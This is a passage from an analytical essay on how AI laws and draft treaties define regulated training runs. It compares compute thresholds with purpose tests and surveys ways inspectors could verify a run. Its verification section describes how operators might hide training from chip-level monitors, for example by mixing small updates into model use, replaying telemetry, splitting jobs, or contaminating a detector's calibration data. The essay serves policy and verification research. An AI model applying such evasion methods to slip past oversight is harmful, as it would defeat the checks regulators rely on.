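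For most providers this uncertainty is tolerable because their duties are fairly light, mainly documentation and respect for copyright. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, and notify the Commission while developing such a model. If the law required a licence before training could start, companies would fight much harder over the meaning of "generality".

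Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The adaptation in the example above would use only a hundred-thousandth. The European rule therefore mostly covers the large first run and does not cover the smaller later run that may determine the model's actual purpose.

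### "Precursor" traits in the American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Its main definition has no compute figure. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law.

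*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. One part of the definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The Stuttgart court reasoned similarly when it treated Ernest Piffl's straight tubes as centrifuge parts because bending them was fairly easy. The same words could cover a very wide range of AI models, since modifying one is often cheap.

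The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article, a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

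The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do both of these things, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw models already in use at the leading companies. That seems right, based on the quoted wording. The sponsors may not see this as much of an objection, because they want to pause advanced development anyway.

"Could lead to" is a weaker link than "especially designed or prepared". It is even weaker than "could be used", the standard that most American agencies applied to Iraq's aluminum tubes, because it requires a prediction about systems that nobody has built. But the bill is difficult to evade with labels, since a research model that a company called a coding assistant would still be covered if it could do the research.

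A developer has to decide whether to start a training run when nobody can yet test the model for the six traits. The bill partly addresses this difficulty through its penalties, which Reason reports would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. A prosecutor would then have to show what the developer knew about the risk, so evidence about plans and state of mind would still matter at trial, even though the definition doesn't use it.

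Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Such a rule would be closer to a ban on an activity. Its drafters would have to define the term almost from scratch, though, because the present bill uses it once and never defines it.

An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, avoids these questions. According to Congress Docket, it defines an advanced AI system as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations, and lets the Secretary of Energy propose another definition, subject to Congress's approval. A developer can work out in advance whether a planned run will exceed that threshold, but two systems on opposite sides of it may be equally dangerous.

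### Draft treaties

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for such agreements, found that they also typically set a training compute threshold and regulate AI above it, usually at a lower figure than existing laws use. People disagree about whether to count compute used after the first stage of training. PauseAI, a campaign group, also counts the number of parameters.

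*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the fullest definition of a training run. It defines a run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters with a learning or search method. This definition doesn't depend on purpose, so it covers a student's weather model as well as a new chatbot. The agreement then uses numerical thresholds to determine how each run is treated.

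| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance and get approval |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Over 10^23 FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

A run of 10^22 FLOP takes around a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a hobbyist is unlikely to reach it by accident. Further training has a lower limit because many powerful models are already public. Any training of a model made before the agreement counts as further training. The definitions don't specify whether the compute from several runs on the same model is added together, so a developer might get around the limit by splitting the training into runs of just under 10^22 FLOP.

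Scher and colleagues defend numerical limits partly by arguing that they avoid disputes over wording. They cite as precedent the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974. They also discuss a treaty that depends on design purpose, the protocol against blinding laser weapons, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. They found that language too weak for their aim because it would not stop somebody from building such a system accidentally.

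Any purpose test in Scher and colleagues' treaty would have a serious problem. A pump designed for a refinery instead of a reactor is harmless, but if they are right about superintelligence, a model that became dangerous while its developer was aiming at something else would be just as dangerous as one made dangerous deliberately.

The draft does refer to purpose in a legal presumption. If a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the parties are to assume that it was trying to create superintelligence. A developer that carried out an unauthorised run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP could not defend itself by showing that it was only modelling the climate. The UN rules for Iraq similarly did not require inspectors to prove what strong aluminum tubing was for.

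The developer could, however, have asked for an exemption first. The treaty's technical body may grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. Exempt runs can exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. This is the part of the draft most like the use condition for graphite. It leaves much to the officials' judgment, because "medical technology" could cover a model that designs drugs, and such a model may also be able to design poisons.

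### How the chemical weapons treaty handles purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 relies much more on purpose than these drafts do. It treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.

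The Chemical Weapons Convention reverses the nuclear rule. It bans a toxic chemical unless its owner has an acceptable reason for having it, so it covers new poisons without an amendment. The Novichok nerve agents, for example, were illegal as weapons before the Convention's members added them to its lists in 2019.

The condition about types and quantities makes intentions easier to check. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. An ink factory that uses a few tonnes a year can show inspectors its recipes and its customers. A government that holds several hundred tonnes but has no ink industry would need to explain the stockpile, even if nobody finds a document about weapons. The Convention also lists chemicals and sets numerical thresholds, so a plant that handles more than a tonne of thiodiglycol in a year has to declare it.

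An AI version might ban training above some threshold except for listed purposes, provided that the type and amount of training fit the stated purpose. The idea has some precedent in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which draws on both the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, though it proposes a moratorium with a compute cap.

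"Type" would apply quite well to training data. A run meant to train a weather-forecasting model should use temperatures, pressures and wind speeds. If a third of its data consists of novels and computer code, that data is the wrong type for the stated purpose.

"Quantity" is harder to judge for training compute. An ink factory uses up its thiodiglycol, so an inspector can compare its purchases with its ink sales. Training compute has no such natural limit, and a weather service that wants ten times as much as last year may just want better forecasts. To judge whether that is excessive, an inspector would have to know what other weather services use, and last year's figures would be a poor guide because the field is growing so fast.

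The list of permitted purposes would also have to be much shorter than the Convention's. Nearly every company that trains a general language model has a peaceful industrial purpose, so the Convention's list would exempt almost all of them. The exemption works for chemicals because the harm comes from someone deciding to poison people. A peaceful purpose offers little protection if the model itself could cause harm that nobody intended.

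### Three runs of the same size

Suppose three organisations each plan a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take about two months on 1,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed. One run will produce a general language model, one a weather model and one a model that designs proteins. The protein run is realistic in size, since ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about half as much computation.

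The table applies three tests: a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the developer's intent to produce a general-purpose model, and both together.

| Run | Threshold alone | Purpose alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Weather model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Protein model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The threshold is the easiest to apply, because an official needs only a reliable count of operations. But it delays a weather service for no obvious reason, and it would miss a fourth organisation that trained an equally capable language model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP by using better data or methods. Scher and colleagues expect this to happen more often as methods improve, which is why their technical body can lower the thresholds.

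The purpose test covers the fourth organisation, but also a student who trains a tiny chatbot over a weekend. A regulator would receive thousands of reports about very weak models. Requiring both conditions would exclude the student and the weather service, but would again miss the fourth organisation.

Whether the rule should cover the protein model depends on what the rule is for. If it is meant to prevent an AI system from escaping human control, exempting a model that only generates amino-acid sequences seems reasonable. If it is meant to prevent biological weapons, the protein model's training run may matter most, and the test should be whether a model is intended for biological design. But that test would miss the general language model, even though its training data probably includes every public biology textbook.

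Under the European criterion, the language model is general-purpose and the weather model is not. The protein model is slightly harder to classify because it writes strings of letters, which a very literal reader might call text, but it should fall outside the definition because it cannot do a wide range of tasks. The draft agreement would prohibit all three runs unless the technical body exempted them. The body could exempt the protein run as medical technology, but the weather run only under the general heading of safe activities. S. 2938 would cover none of the three, because they are 50 times smaller than its threshold.

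A dishonest developer could describe the language model as an assistant that answers farmers' questions about the weather. The product would be narrow, and the company could sell it that way for a year. The training run would not be controlled under a purpose test based on marketing, but it would be under one based on the type of training, because a model has to learn language in general before it can answer such questions.

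### What could prove a run's purpose

The written plans for a training run are the closest equivalent of an engineer's drawings. A company about to spend millions on a run will usually have a budget, a technical proposal and perhaps a presentation for investors. Only records from the time of development should count, as under the American rule for parts.

The training code shows the form of the inputs and outputs. A weather model takes in a grid of measurements and returns another grid. A protein model works with an alphabet of about 20 amino acids, while a language model works with many thousands of word pieces. The rest of the code may be nearly identical.

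The data is probably the best evidence, because it is where a protein run and a language run differ most. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, but an inspector can take a random sample. If a share p of the files is undeclared material, the chance of missing all of it in n files is:

chance of missing it = (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of the files are undeclared, an inspector who checks a random sample of 500 has about a 0.7 percent chance of missing all of them. But 1 percent of 11 trillion tokens is 110 billion, enough to train a small language model, so a cautious inspector might want a larger sample.

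Sampling also fails if the developer shows inspectors one dataset and trains on another. Logs can help detect this, and so can "training transcripts", which the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed. The developer saves snapshots of the model during the run, and a verifier can then repeat a short stretch of training from one snapshot with the declared data and check whether it leads to the next snapshot.

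The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require nearly all of this before a run above 10^22 FLOP could start. The developer would have to submit all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would each have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could ask for copies of the model during training. Companies would object to showing their most valuable secrets to a rival government's inspectors. Supervised, logged access and a ban on removing data from the site are meant to reassure them.

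A less intrusive option is to prove one property of a run while keeping the rest secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a protected chip works on it, could let a customer prove specific facts about its workload to a regulator. Ideally, a customer could prove that a run used only particular weather files, but it could not use the chip to prove that the run was for weather forecasting.

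Testing the finished model is the best way to find out what it can do. But the tests come only after training, and they may understate the model's abilities if a little further training would bring out more. They are also poor evidence of intent, because a model may be able to do things it wasn't built to do. Spinning Iraq's aluminum tubes at high speed was poor evidence of their purpose for the same reason.

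### Telling training from other work

An inspector who cannot see the code or data can still measure the chips. Three studies in 2026 tried to identify what a chip was doing without access to the software. They got good results, but on a narrower question than what the computation was for.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already report about once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. It recognised training with 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip. Rahman and Tajdari also tested it against 20 ways of disguising training. Detection fell to about 43 percent in the hardest case, where the operator mixed small training updates into ordinary use of a model. The more basic weakness is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings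 and could use it to replay old ones.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was identifiable mainly from the step in which the chip updates the model's parameters, when the signal is quieter than during the surrounding calculations.

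They then made 680 more recordings of disguised training. The classifier caught three of the four disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even when its own training had included no examples of that disguise. It caught the fourth, which again mixed small updates into ordinary use, only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule for detecting the update step raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

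Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach by training a detector only on the operator's declared work, with no examples of cheating. The detector raised an alarm at anything else. Over a day of testing on one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The model was tiny, with 168 million parameters.

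This method depends on a clean recording of the declared work. When Kimpson mixed 18 short stretches of training into the 340 stretches used to set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no unusual alarms to warn the inspector. It still flagged openly run training almost every time, so a simple check would have suggested that the detector was working.

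None of these experiments tested whether an outsider can tell a language run from a protein run. In the Gargiulo and Kulp study, every AI workload was a language model. The two kinds of run can use the same type of network and the same arithmetic, so the current they draw may look very similar. Kimpson's method might help by recording a declared weather run and watching for departures from it. However, the declared work in that experiment was idling and running a finished model, not training.

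A large training run uses thousands of chips, but Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate size as a poor way to identify one internationally, because a government that controls all the chips can split a large job into small ones that look innocent. They also doubt that traffic between chips in a server is much help, since training and running a model both produce it.

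An inspector may soon be able to establish that a data center is training a model even when its operator denies it. To learn the training's purpose, the inspector would still need the training data or some proof about it.

### When a narrow run produces broad abilities

A purpose test is reliable only if developers get roughly what they aim for. Engineers who design a pump don't discover later that it also enriches uranium, but AI developers have found comparably unexpected abilities in their models. Language models trained to predict the next word turned out to be able to translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, though nobody had set out to teach them these skills.

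Scher and colleagues would rather limit runs by the abilities of the resulting model, but they write that nobody can confidently predict these before training. They use compute instead because it is an available measure. If abilities are that hard to predict, a developer's honest statement of a run's purpose could also be wrong.

A supporter of exemptions can answer that data limits what a model can learn. A model trained only on grids of temperature and pressure will not learn to write computer viruses, however long the training lasts. I think this argument is convincing for weather models and fairly convincing for protein models.

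It is much less so for a run that trains only on computer code. Code is full of comments in ordinary language, and programming is a large part of AI research, the subject of the first precursor trait in the American bill. A "scientific assistant" trained on research papers would raise the same doubt. An exemption based on data and outputs would handle these cases better than one based on purpose, because it could exclude code and prose by name.

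Inspectors could also test the model as it trains. The draft agreement allows the technical body to pause a run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities, and it keeps exempt runs under supervision. Testing helps if the abilities appear gradually and the testers know what to look for. The rules could also give narrow-purpose runs a higher compute limit instead of no limit, which would reduce the damage from misjudging a run.

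Under the European approach, a model that turns out to have significant generality is later reclassified as general-purpose, even if its maker planned otherwise. That is good enough when the consequence is a duty to write documentation, but it would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent the model from existing.
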